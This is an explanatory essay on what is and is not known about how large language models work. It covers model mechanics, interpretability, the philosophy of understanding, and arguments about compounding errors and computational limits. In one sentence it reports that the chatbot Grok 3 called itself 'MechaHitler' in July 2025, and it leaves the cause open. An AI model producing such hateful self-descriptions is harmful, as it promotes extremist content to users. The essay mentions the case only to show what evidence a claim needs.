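# Understanding AI Systems: What General Claims Require and How Abstractions Relate to Mechanisms

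## What is known and not known about how an AI system works

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Programmers write the code that runs the model, but not the rules it uses to finish a poem or find a mistake in a contract. Those rules come from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's predictions fit an enormous body of text.

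People make sweeping claims about language models. Some say that a model only predicts the next word, others that nobody knows how it works, and others that it has a model of the world. These claims depend on different kinds of knowledge about the system. Some of that knowledge is complete and numerically exact, and some of it barely exists. Telling which is which requires looking at how the system computes.

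### From text to a prediction

In February 2026, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a complete language model in 200 lines of Python. It trains on about 32,000 first names and then makes up new ones, such as "kamon" and "karia". Commercial models are far larger and more heavily engineered, but Karpathy says the core algorithm is the same, so the small program is a good place to see it.

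The program first cuts text into tokens and gives each one an ID number. In microgpt, the tokens are the 26 letters plus a marker for the start or end of a name. A commercial model has around 100,000 tokens, mostly common words and pieces of rarer ones. Because the ID numbers are arbitrary labels, the program looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This list has 16 numbers in microgpt and over 10,000 in the largest models. The program then adds a second vector for the token's position in the text.

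These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two steps. The attention step is the only one that moves information between positions. For each token, the network computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of each token so far to score how well they match, and the scores determine how much of each token's value is added to the current position. In the name "emma", for example, the query at the second "m" might match the key of the earlier "e", which would bring information about a recent vowel to the position where the network predicts the next letter.

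The other step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a table of numbers to get a list four times as long, sets every negative entry to zero, and multiplies the result by a second table to return it to the original length. The units that produce the entries of the longer list are called neurons, and microgpt has 64 of them. A neuron's output is an activation, as is any other value the network computes while processing an input. The numbers in the tables are the weights, which training has fixed, so they stay the same from one input to the next.

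Both steps add their result to the vector they received and do not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write this as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector that entered the first layer and the other terms are what each attention step and each MLP contributed. The sum matters to anyone who wants to take the network apart, since it lets them ask what a single component put in.

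After the last layer, one more table of weights turns the vector into a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again. A chatbot produces a three-page answer by repeating this loop a few thousand times.

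Before training, the weights are random numbers and the output is gibberish. Training runs the model over a real name and checks, at each position, the probability $p$ it gave to the letter that came next. The loss for that letter is $-\log p$, which is zero when $p$ is one and grows without limit as $p$ nears zero. The program uses calculus to work out how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers it. Before training, microgpt has a loss of about 3.3, the same as blind guessing among 27 tokens. After 1,000 rounds, which take a minute on a laptop, the loss is about 2.37, equivalent to giving the right letter a probability of roughly 9%, up from under 4%.

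Microgpt has 4,192 weights in a single layer. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights in a hundred layers or more, and they train on trillions of tokens for months. Developers then continue training them on curated conversations, and after that on the model's own answers, scored by people, another model or an algorithm. This stage, called post-training, turns a program that continues documents into one that behaves like an assistant.

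### The recipe, the arithmetic and the learned algorithm

Everything so far is public and uncontroversial. The architecture, training procedure and objective are the recipe for a model, and the people who built it know that recipe exactly. As Gyges points out in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, they had to write it as code to make the model.

Anyone who holds the weights can also repeat the computation of any single run and print every number in it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on each neuron, data that no neuroscientist has ever had. Yet the numbers "don't add up to an explanation". For example, we could know that a neuron in layer 40 had an activation of 0.83 while the model was writing a sonnet without knowing what the neuron contributed to the sonnet.

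Researchers know the training recipe and the arithmetic a network performs, but they only partly understand the procedure that training has built into the weights. As Barez and colleagues put it, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give examples from image recognition. Some networks recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and some identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. The engineers knew the architecture, the data and the objective, but the training code didn't specify these cues, so someone had to study the trained networks to find them.

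Researchers have worked out some of the procedures language models use, such as how a model retrieves a relevant word from earlier in a sentence. Quanta Magazine reports that some models follow different procedures for trivial variations of one task, and that some have several independent groups of components that do the same job. In some cases, when researchers switched off one part of a network, other parts took over its function.

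### Two kinds of black box

People often sum all this up with the phrase "black box", which can mean two different things. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes a function too complicated for any human to understand from one that its owner keeps secret. Her main example of secrecy is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Its maker does not disclose the formula. But *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that, going by the documentation, a human could understand the formula, so publishing it would be enough to make it understandable. Rudin also found that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS does.

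Anyone can download the weights of an open language model, but reading them doesn't reveal how the model writes a sonnet. Outsiders studying the leading commercial models face a further obstacle, because the companies keep the weights and training data secret. Often, outsiders can study only the models' behaviour. Employees with full access have the weights and data, but they still have to work out how the model uses those weights to produce its answers.

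People may not understand how a finished network gets from input to output, or how training produced that network. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes these two problems and attributes the second in large part to the complexity of the training process, because designers with a complete record of every step may still not see why the network turned out as it did.

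### Marr's three levels

In *Vision*, the neuroscientist Marr (1982) used the example of a cash register to argue that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels.

The computational level concerns what a device computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Mathematically, these expectations define addition. One can know all this without knowing how the register works inside.

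The algorithmic level covers how the device represents numbers and what steps it takes with them. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, XXXVII or, in binary, 100101, and the choice affects which tasks are easy. Decimal notation makes it easy to recognize powers of ten, binary makes it easy to recognize powers of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication difficult. With decimal digits, the usual algorithm adds from the right and carries, though other algorithms produce the same totals.

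The implementation level consists of the wires and transistors, or the pencil a child uses to do the same sum by the same algorithm. Marr also mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that never loses at tic-tac-toe.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. A correct total on the receipt does not show whether the register carries digits or looks up sums in a stored table, and someone with the wiring diagram would still have to work out which it does. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the same scheme to language models, roughly as follows.

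| Level | Cash register | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Addition, because bills must obey its rules | Predicting the next token, because the training objective rewards it |
| Algorithmic | Decimal digits, added from the right with carrying | Learned in training, known only in part |
| Implementation | Gears or transistors | Weights and activations |

The gap is in the middle row. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, call it mystification to say that we do not know how neural networks work. They argue that we designed and built them, so we know their structure, their purpose and the mathematical function we ask them to approximate. They add that many well-understood systems, including pendulums, behave in ways nobody can predict. They are right about that, and right that "understanding" has no agreed technical meaning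 in the debate over whether anyone understands these systems. But the things they list belong to the top and bottom rows, and complete knowledge of both would not have revealed the fishermen's fingers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) similarly objects to settling arguments by redescribing a model as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication. Neither description identifies the causal mechanism in between.

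### The vocabulary of interpretability

The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to fill in the middle row by reverse-engineering the algorithms a trained network has learned. A mechanism is the parts of a system and the causal steps by which they produce a behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) takes this idea from the philosopher William Bechtel and the cognitive scientist Adele Abrahamsen, who put equal weight on the parts, what each part does, and how they are organised. An abstraction is a description that leaves out detail and keeps only some variables and the relations between them. For example, "It adds from the right and carries" is an abstraction of the cash register that keeps the digits and drops the voltages. The theory of causal abstraction tries to define exactly when such a description is true of a given network.

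Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Neurons are the obvious parts, but many of them respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore turned increasingly to features, though some dispute this move. A feature is a property of the input that the network is said to represent, often as a direction in the space of activations. Such a direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or weakening the feature changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

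Researchers can look for a feature with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, though the network may not use it. A probe can also detect only properties that researchers chose to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this restriction because nobody specifies its features in advance. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. People or other models label the features afterwards.

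A circuit is a part of the network that researchers say carries out one behaviour. They draw it as a diagram in which the nodes are components or features and the arrows show the flow of information. Ku and colleagues classify circuits as implementation, but a good circuit diagram also shows the steps of a computation, so the boundary between Marr's algorithmic and implementation levels is less clear in a network than in a cash register.

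Researchers test such claims with interventions, in which they set an internal value by hand and watch what changes downstream. In the best-known case, which Gyges retells, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature in the model Claude that was active when the text concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed the feature at a high value, Claude brought up the bridge even when it made no sense to.

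### Where the field stands in 2026

The survey by Barez and colleagues, which covers methods up to mid-2026, describes a field with powerful tools but unsettled standards. A decade ago, researchers inspected neurons one at a time. Now sparse autoencoders extract millions of features from a single model, and language models label them. But most methods for finding circuits explain only why a model produced one particular token, and behaviour that unfolds over a long answer is much harder to trace. A circuit may also capture one causal path and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Even researchers who correctly identify a mechanism may be unable to control the behaviour reliably.

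Researchers disagree about what to aim for. Some want a complete causal account of what a model computes, while others will settle for partial knowledge that helps them detect or steer particular behaviours. Researchers also use words like "feature" inconsistently, and have often accepted explanations because they looked plausible, without testing them rigorously. The survey ranks better evaluation among the field's most pressing problems. It also notes that much of this work rests on a largely untested belief that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer.

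Barez and colleagues regard these as open challenges and see no fundamental barrier, but Gyges suspects that a large and highly optimised system may have no explanation shorter than the system itself. Size alone does not rule out a shorter explanation. Marr gave the example of gas in a bottle. Nobody could follow every particle, but physicists describe the gas very well using temperature, pressure and density. Whether trained networks can be described in a similar way is an empirical question, and nobody has yet found such a description for most of what a large language model does.

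## How much understanding a general claim requires

Understanding something doesn't require knowing everything about it. Physicists can understand the gas in a bottle without following any of its particles. How much a person needs to know depends on the claim they want to make. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes understanding why something is so from understanding a whole subject. For example, someone can understand why a chatbot refused a particular request and still be far from understanding language models.

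Philosophers of science once distrusted the word "understanding" because they associated it with a feeling. Carl Hempel pointed out that a poor explanation can leave people satisfied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), interest in the topic revived after Henk de Regt argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Several philosophers have since looked for a firmer definition, usually an ability that someone who only feels they understand would lack.

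### What a person who understands can do

For Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, a good explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. His example is the electric field near a long charged wire:

$$E = \frac{\lambda}{2\pi\varepsilon_0 r}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the charge on each metre of wire, $r$ is the distance from it and $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant. Anyone with this formula can work out that the field halves when the distance doubles and doubles when the charge doubles. Someone who knows only that wires like this one always have a field of a certain strength can predict that strength without knowing what it depends on.

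Hitchcock and Woodward add that the change must be an idealised intervention, one that affects the outcome only through the factor being changed. If a gardener gives a plant more water and also moves it into the sun, we can't tell from its growth what the water did. Researchers who set activations by hand inside a network face the same problem.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that on Woodward's early account the best explanation is the one that answers the most what-if questions, so a high-level explanation could never be better than a more detailed one. The best explanation of everything a language model does would then be the complete list of its weights. With enough computing power, the weights can be used to answer any such question, but by themselves they explain very little.

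In Michael Strevens's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes, an explanation includes only what makes a difference to the thing it explains. The exact angle at which a rock hits a window affects where the shards land, but if the window would have broken at any angle, the angle doesn't help explain why it broke. Other philosophers want as much relevant detail as possible. Carl Craver regards a famous model of the nerve impulse as only a sketch of a mechanism, because it left out how the channels in the cell membrane open and close. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that there is no single right way to divide up a neural network, and that the best choice depends on the researchers' goal, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception. That seems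 right for general claims too, since one can't decide which details are relevant before knowing what the claim is.

De Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a different test in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005). They held that scientists understand a theory if they can see its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. For example, heating a sealed container of gas makes the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise. This reasoning requires no equation, but it does take some skill, and a beginner may not see what a physicist sees at a glance. A person who has to run a language model to find out what it will do fails this test, even if the run is exact.

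### Useful falsehoods

The molecules in the textbook account of a gas are not quite real ones. The ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT,$$

relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of an amount $n$ of gas, with $R$ a constant. It describes particles that take up no space and never attract one another, and no such gas exists. Catherine Elgin calls assumptions like these "felicitous falsehoods" in *True Enough* (2017). She argues that they contribute to understanding because they bring out features that real gases share with the imaginary one. Angela Potochnik makes a similar case in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017). Scientists often have no plan to replace their idealisations with the truth, she argues, because leaving out the complications helps them see a causal pattern that many different systems follow.

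The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits John Greco with a useful distinction between the thing someone understands and the representation they use to understand it. A map of Midtown Manhattan, for example, is a representation of the streets. A visitor can use it to find the right corner even if its avenues are the wrong width and colour.

Someone who relies on an idealisation may not know where it fails. Physicists measured gases and learned roughly where the ideal gas law goes wrong: at high pressure, where the size of the molecules matters, and near the point where the gas turns to liquid. Someone who pictures a language model as a database that looks up facts also has a simple and satisfying idealisation, but may have no measurements to show where it fails.

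Emily Sullivan replies in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that understanding is often limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to represent, rather than by the model's simplicity or opacity. One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which counters on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours are the same colour. Even mild preferences produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. The model is easy to follow, but whether it explains segregation in an actual city depends on evidence about why people there moved. A neural network that classifies skin lesions is far harder to follow, yet doctors have plenty of independent evidence that a lesion's appearance is connected with cancer.

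Sullivan writes about networks that scientists use to learn about something else. When the network itself is what we want to understand, its opacity is a problem again. But her point still applies to simplified descriptions of networks. Even a clear circuit diagram explains nothing about a model until someone has evidence that the model works that way.

### Checking one's own understanding

People are poor judges of whether they would pass any of these tests. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", and *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered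 a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, they gave lower scores. They had overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes. Later researchers found the illusion in experts too.

One likely cause is that people confuse being able to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. People who use a chatbot every day can easily make the same mistake about it.

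Writing out an explanation is a quick check that anyone can try before making a claim about AI, but it is less precise than it seems. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one and rate all six again. Ratings also fell for the devices that people had not explained. In a second experiment, some participants copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything, and their ratings fell about half as much as those of people who wrote explanations. Part of the drop comes from answering twice, and part seems to be a general loss of confidence. Missing steps in a written explanation are therefore a better guide to what someone doesn't understand than how much less confident they feel after writing it.

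Predicting an AI system's decisions is a better test of understanding than feeling that one understands it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who read explanations of an AI system's behaviour felt that they understood it, but then did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

Scientists are also prone to illusions of understanding, as *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, describe how Isaac Newton worked out which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. His calculation was correct, but the reason he gave for the answer was wrong. In Woodward's terms, it would have led to wrong answers to what-if questions about slight variants of the problem. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil also warn that accurate prediction gives people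 the impression that they understand a model, and include ChatGPT among their examples. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, is more optimistic, and thinks scientists can expose such illusions if they treat every explanation as provisional and commit to their predictions before seeing the data.

### Sorting a claim by its subject

Anyone making or judging a general claim about AI can write it down, identify what it is about, and split it if it concerns several things. They can then ask what someone would have to know to justify each part, and whether the person making the claim knows it. Marr's levels sort descriptions of a single device, but claims about AI also concern how a system came about and what it does to the world, so the table needs rows for those too.

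| Subject | Example of a claim | What one needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | "The model gave this word a probability of 92%." | The weights, the input and the code, or a reliable record of the run |
| Architecture | "Ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as many attention comparisons." | The design of that particular model |
| Training | "The last round of training made it more flattering." | What the developers changed, and how versions with and without the change behave |
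| Behaviour | "It answers medical questions less accurately in Swahili than in English." | Results from a fair sample of questions in both languages, for a named version |
| Learned mechanism | "It adds numbers by carrying digits, as children do." | Evidence from inside the network, including interventions, that excludes other methods |
| Social effect | "AI will cure most diseases within ten years." | What AI can do, and how laboratories, drug trials, regulators and hospitals work |

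Several of these claims require no knowledge of the learned mechanism. Similarly, a randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, an AI system that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Where researchers could compare these predictions with data, a high fraction were very accurate. That record seems to justify trusting its next prediction, at least for similar proteins, even if nobody can say how the network arrived at it.

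Many arguments about AI go wrong because one sentence makes claims about different aspects of a system. "It only predicts the next word" is true of a language model's output, but the word "only" adds a claim about the learned mechanism. "Nobody knows how it works" is false of the model's arithmetic and an exaggeration about the learned mechanism.

In July 2025 Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". Authentic transcripts are enough to establish that it did so, but they can't show whether its developers told it to or caused it by accident while trying to change something else. Establishing that requires information about its training and instructions.

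### Whether outsiders can judge

Most people who make claims about AI have never built a language model. *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, distinguishes contributory experts, who can do the work of a field, from interactional experts, who can't but have talked with those who do for so long that they can discuss it fluently and make sound judgements about it. This view is more careful than the suggestion, sometimes made by people who have built language models, that nobody else is entitled to an opinion.

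Collins tested this on himself. He had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, without doing any of the physics. In a 2006 test, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two chose Collins.

Being unable to build a system does not disqualify someone from judging claims about it, but that doesn't mean a weekend of reading is enough. Collins and Evans rank knowledge from technical papers alone below interactional expertise, because a reader who never talks to specialists may not learn which papers the specialists ignore.

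Their distinction also raises the question of what a given expert contributes to. An engineer who trains language models is a contributory expert on training, but may know no more than a layperson about how a hospital adopts new software. An outsider can learn what the builders know by talking to them for long enough, but much about the mechanisms that models learn is not yet known to anyone.

### How much the internals matter

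*What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says "Probably not" when asking whether people in AI policy need to be able to sketch the query, key and value matrices. These matrices are part of the transformer, the design with attention steps that today's language models use. The supplement describes two programmers who went around a conference on AI policy in Washington asking people to explain the transformer. Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, was the only person they had found who could, which worried him a bit.

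They do think that some technical knowledge pays. A treaty on AI could have separate rules for training a model and for running it, and its drafters should know both that these are separate stages today and that a new algorithm might merge them. The cost of long documents matters as well. In the standard design, each token's query meets the key of every token so far, including its own, so a text of $n$ tokens requires

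$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

comparisons. That is about 500,000 for a thousand tokens and 50 million for ten thousand. Developers can't simply buy ten times the computing power and expect a model to handle a project ten times as large, unless they also find a cleverer method.

Other details add very little. Yudkowsky admits he does not remember exactly how SwiGLU, a variant of the MLP step, differs from a similar component. Soares and Yudkowsky do consider it worth knowing that the paper introducing SwiGLU offered no explanation of why it worked and credited "divine benevolence". They conclude that learning a little about language models lets people see how little anybody knows about them. The example is good evidence that engineers find some improvements by trial and error. It is much weaker support for the thesis of their book, because we cannot infer what a future system would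 do from not knowing why a component helps.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise questions in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that belong in the last row of the table. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. If AI finds promising drugs much faster, for example, clinical trials will still take years. They then ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently, a step they think sceptics often don't take. Knowing about queries and keys won't help answer either question.

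Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In one of their examples, a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did far worse in hospitals than in internal validation. Even a sound result about how a system behaves in one setting may be a poor guide to its effect in another.

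The two camps differ most over whether a sufficiently capable system would have to wait for institutions. Soares and Yudkowsky fear one that would not. If they are right, knowing what such a system has learned to pursue matters much more than knowing about hospitals and regulators. Kapoor and colleagues call the belief that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks technological determinism, and note that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics hold it. They are also looking for early signs that they are wrong by testing whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers in the first round, and the team plans to repeat the test regularly as models improve.

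## Judging claims drawn from a system's design or its test results

Evidence from inside a network is hard to get, so most general claims about AI start from easier evidence, such as a system's design or its test results. Some people argue from design that there must be things a language model can't do because it writes one token at a time. Others argue from test results that a model can't reason because it failed a puzzle, or that it can because it passed an exam. Both kinds of argument use evidence from one row of the table of claims to support a conclusion in another, the row about learned mechanisms. They sometimes succeed, and a reader with no access to the weights can often tell when they don't.

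### Do errors compound?

The best-known argument from design appears in Yann LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides of a lecture at Harvard. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that language models of the current kind are "doomed". (His slides also deny that they know how the world works, a claim that needs tests of its own.) He starts from the premise that every token has some probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is correct only if none of them does, so

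$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

Suppose the chance of an error is 1% per token and the answer is 1,000 tokens long, or about 750 words. Then

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

which is about one chance in 23,000. LeCun concluded that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The argument's algebra is right. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists its assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. When LeCun repeated the argument at New York University in September 2025, his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to the news site PPC Land.

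The assumption that models never recover does most of the damage. It holds for some tasks, since a wrong digit in a phone number stays wrong. But someone who writes "The total is 52. No, I forgot the tax, so it's 57" has given the right answer, with a wrong number in the middle. Suppose a model later corrects 99% of its errors. Only one error in a hundred then survives, and the same answer of 1,000 tokens comes out right about nine times in ten:

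$$(1 - 0.01 \times 0.01)^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

With correction at a fixed rate, the chance of success still decays exponentially, but it halves about every 6,900 tokens instead of every 69. Miranda also describes a rival model in which the decay eventually stops. At each step, a language model that is on track goes wrong with probability $e$, and one that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability $r$. Over a long text, the chance of being on track settles at $r/(r+e)$. The table compares the three cases for an error rate of 1%, and the last column assumes a 5% chance per token of getting back on track.

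| Length in tokens | No correction | 99% of errors corrected | Model can get back on track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.37 | 0.83 |

All three columns describe systems that write one token at a time, so we can't infer a real model's column from its design and have to measure it instead.

The 99% figure is only there to illustrate the arithmetic, and measured rates are much lower. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted errors in models' reasoning on maths problems and let the models continue. Every model caught some of the errors, with phrases like "Wait a minute, let me double-check that". But all of them did noticeably worse than without the planted errors, except DeepSeek-R1, a "reasoning model" trained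 to write out long working before it answers. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out long tasks, cites a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest model only 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. These rates can't be put directly into a formula about tokens.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested the other assumptions with a task simple enough for small models. Each model was given a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best model was more likely than not to have made an error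 within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

The accuracy of each turn had fallen as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation history to include more or fewer wrong totals. The more errors a model's past answers contained, the more new ones it made. So errors aren't independent, and these models did worse than LeCun's formula predicts.

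The same team found that reasoning models escaped this effect. Without written reasoning, the model DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four steps of the task in one go. R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. All of them write one token at a time. Sinha and colleagues also solve LeCun's formula for length. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, the number of steps at which its chance of a perfect run falls to one half is

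$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

An accuracy of 99% gives 69 steps and an accuracy of 99.9% gives 693. An improvement too small to notice on a short test therefore makes the model useful for tasks ten times as long. The formula LeCun used to predict a dead end can also be used to predict rapid progress.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to the constant error rate. They cite measurements in which only 5% to 10% of tokens matter in the sense that getting them right depends on distant context. The others, such as the "of" in "the Bank of England", are nearly certain. They propose

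$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $k$ is the number of key tokens and the two values of $e$ are the error rates for key tokens and for the rest. If 90 tokens in 1,000 are key, with an error rate of 1%, and the others never go wrong, the chance of a correct answer is about 0.40 instead of 0.00004. But if the share stays at 9%, an answer of 10,000 tokens contains 900 key tokens and the chance falls to about 0.0001. The decay slows down only if key tokens get rarer as texts get longer. Arbuzov and colleagues offer that as a hypothesis, and they say themselves that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark.

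By October 2026 there was more direct evidence. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* covers OpenAI's announcement that one of its internal models had found a proof refuting a famous conjecture in computer science, and that the proof had passed a check in Lean, a programming language that verifies every step. One uncorrected mistake can make a whole proof worthless. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still starts from the premise that a model can't roll back an early error. That is literally true, since a model can't delete a token it has written, but it can write another token that overrules the first.

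### What a single pass can't compute

LeCun makes a second argument from design in his slides, that a language model performs a constant number of computing steps between input and output. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) had already proved a precise version of this in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. Unlike the argument about errors, their result is a theorem about what transformers can compute, however well they are trained.

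The theorem compares transformers with circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate checks whether at least (or at most) some fixed number of its inputs, which are zeros and ones, are ones. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when the depth is the same for all input lengths and the number of gates grows only polynomially with the length, for example as its square or cube. In the "uniform" version, a simple procedure must also be able to produce the circuit for any given length.

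Merrill and Sabharwal assume that a transformer's numbers have on the order of $\log n$ bits of precision for an input of $n$ tokens, which is generous compared with the fixed 16 or 32 bits of real models. They prove that uniform TC⁰ circuits can reproduce anything such a transformer computes in one pass. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) covers precision far beyond anything practical, so coarse rounding doesn't seem to cause the limit.

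The limit comes from the network's fixed number of layers. A model with 100 layers uses the same 100 whether the prompt contains ten tokens or ten thousand, so a longer prompt adds work done in parallel but no more sequential steps. This parallelism also lets developers train transformers on enormous amounts of text, and Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design with this advantage will have a similar limit.

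A model with a fixed number of layers seems unable to solve some problems, such as determining whether a set of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C" leads to a contradiction. A person can solve this by going through the rules, writing down each new fact, and repeating until no new facts turn up. The number of rounds can grow with the number of rules, but the model can't add layers to match. Solving systems of linear equations exactly also seems to be beyond such a model.

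The theorem applies to one pass through the network, so it doesn't show that language models can't reason through long chains of rules. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a model which reads its own previous output falls outside their setup. Every chatbot does this. It can write down a new fact, read it on the next pass, and derive another, so the number of steps in sequence grows with the amount of text it writes. The same two researchers later proved, for a somewhat idealised transformer, that intermediate steps remove this limit. If the number of steps may grow polynomially with the length of the input, the model can solve every problem in P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. The proof shows that some setting of the weights could do this, but training may not find it.

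The limit also applies only to sufficiently large inputs, so a single pass may still handle twenty rules. Applying the theorem to particular problems also depends on unproved conjectures. For the problem about rules and for linear equations, the conjecture is that uniform TC⁰ is smaller than P. For the general problem of satisfying a logical formula, it is that TC⁰ is smaller than NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

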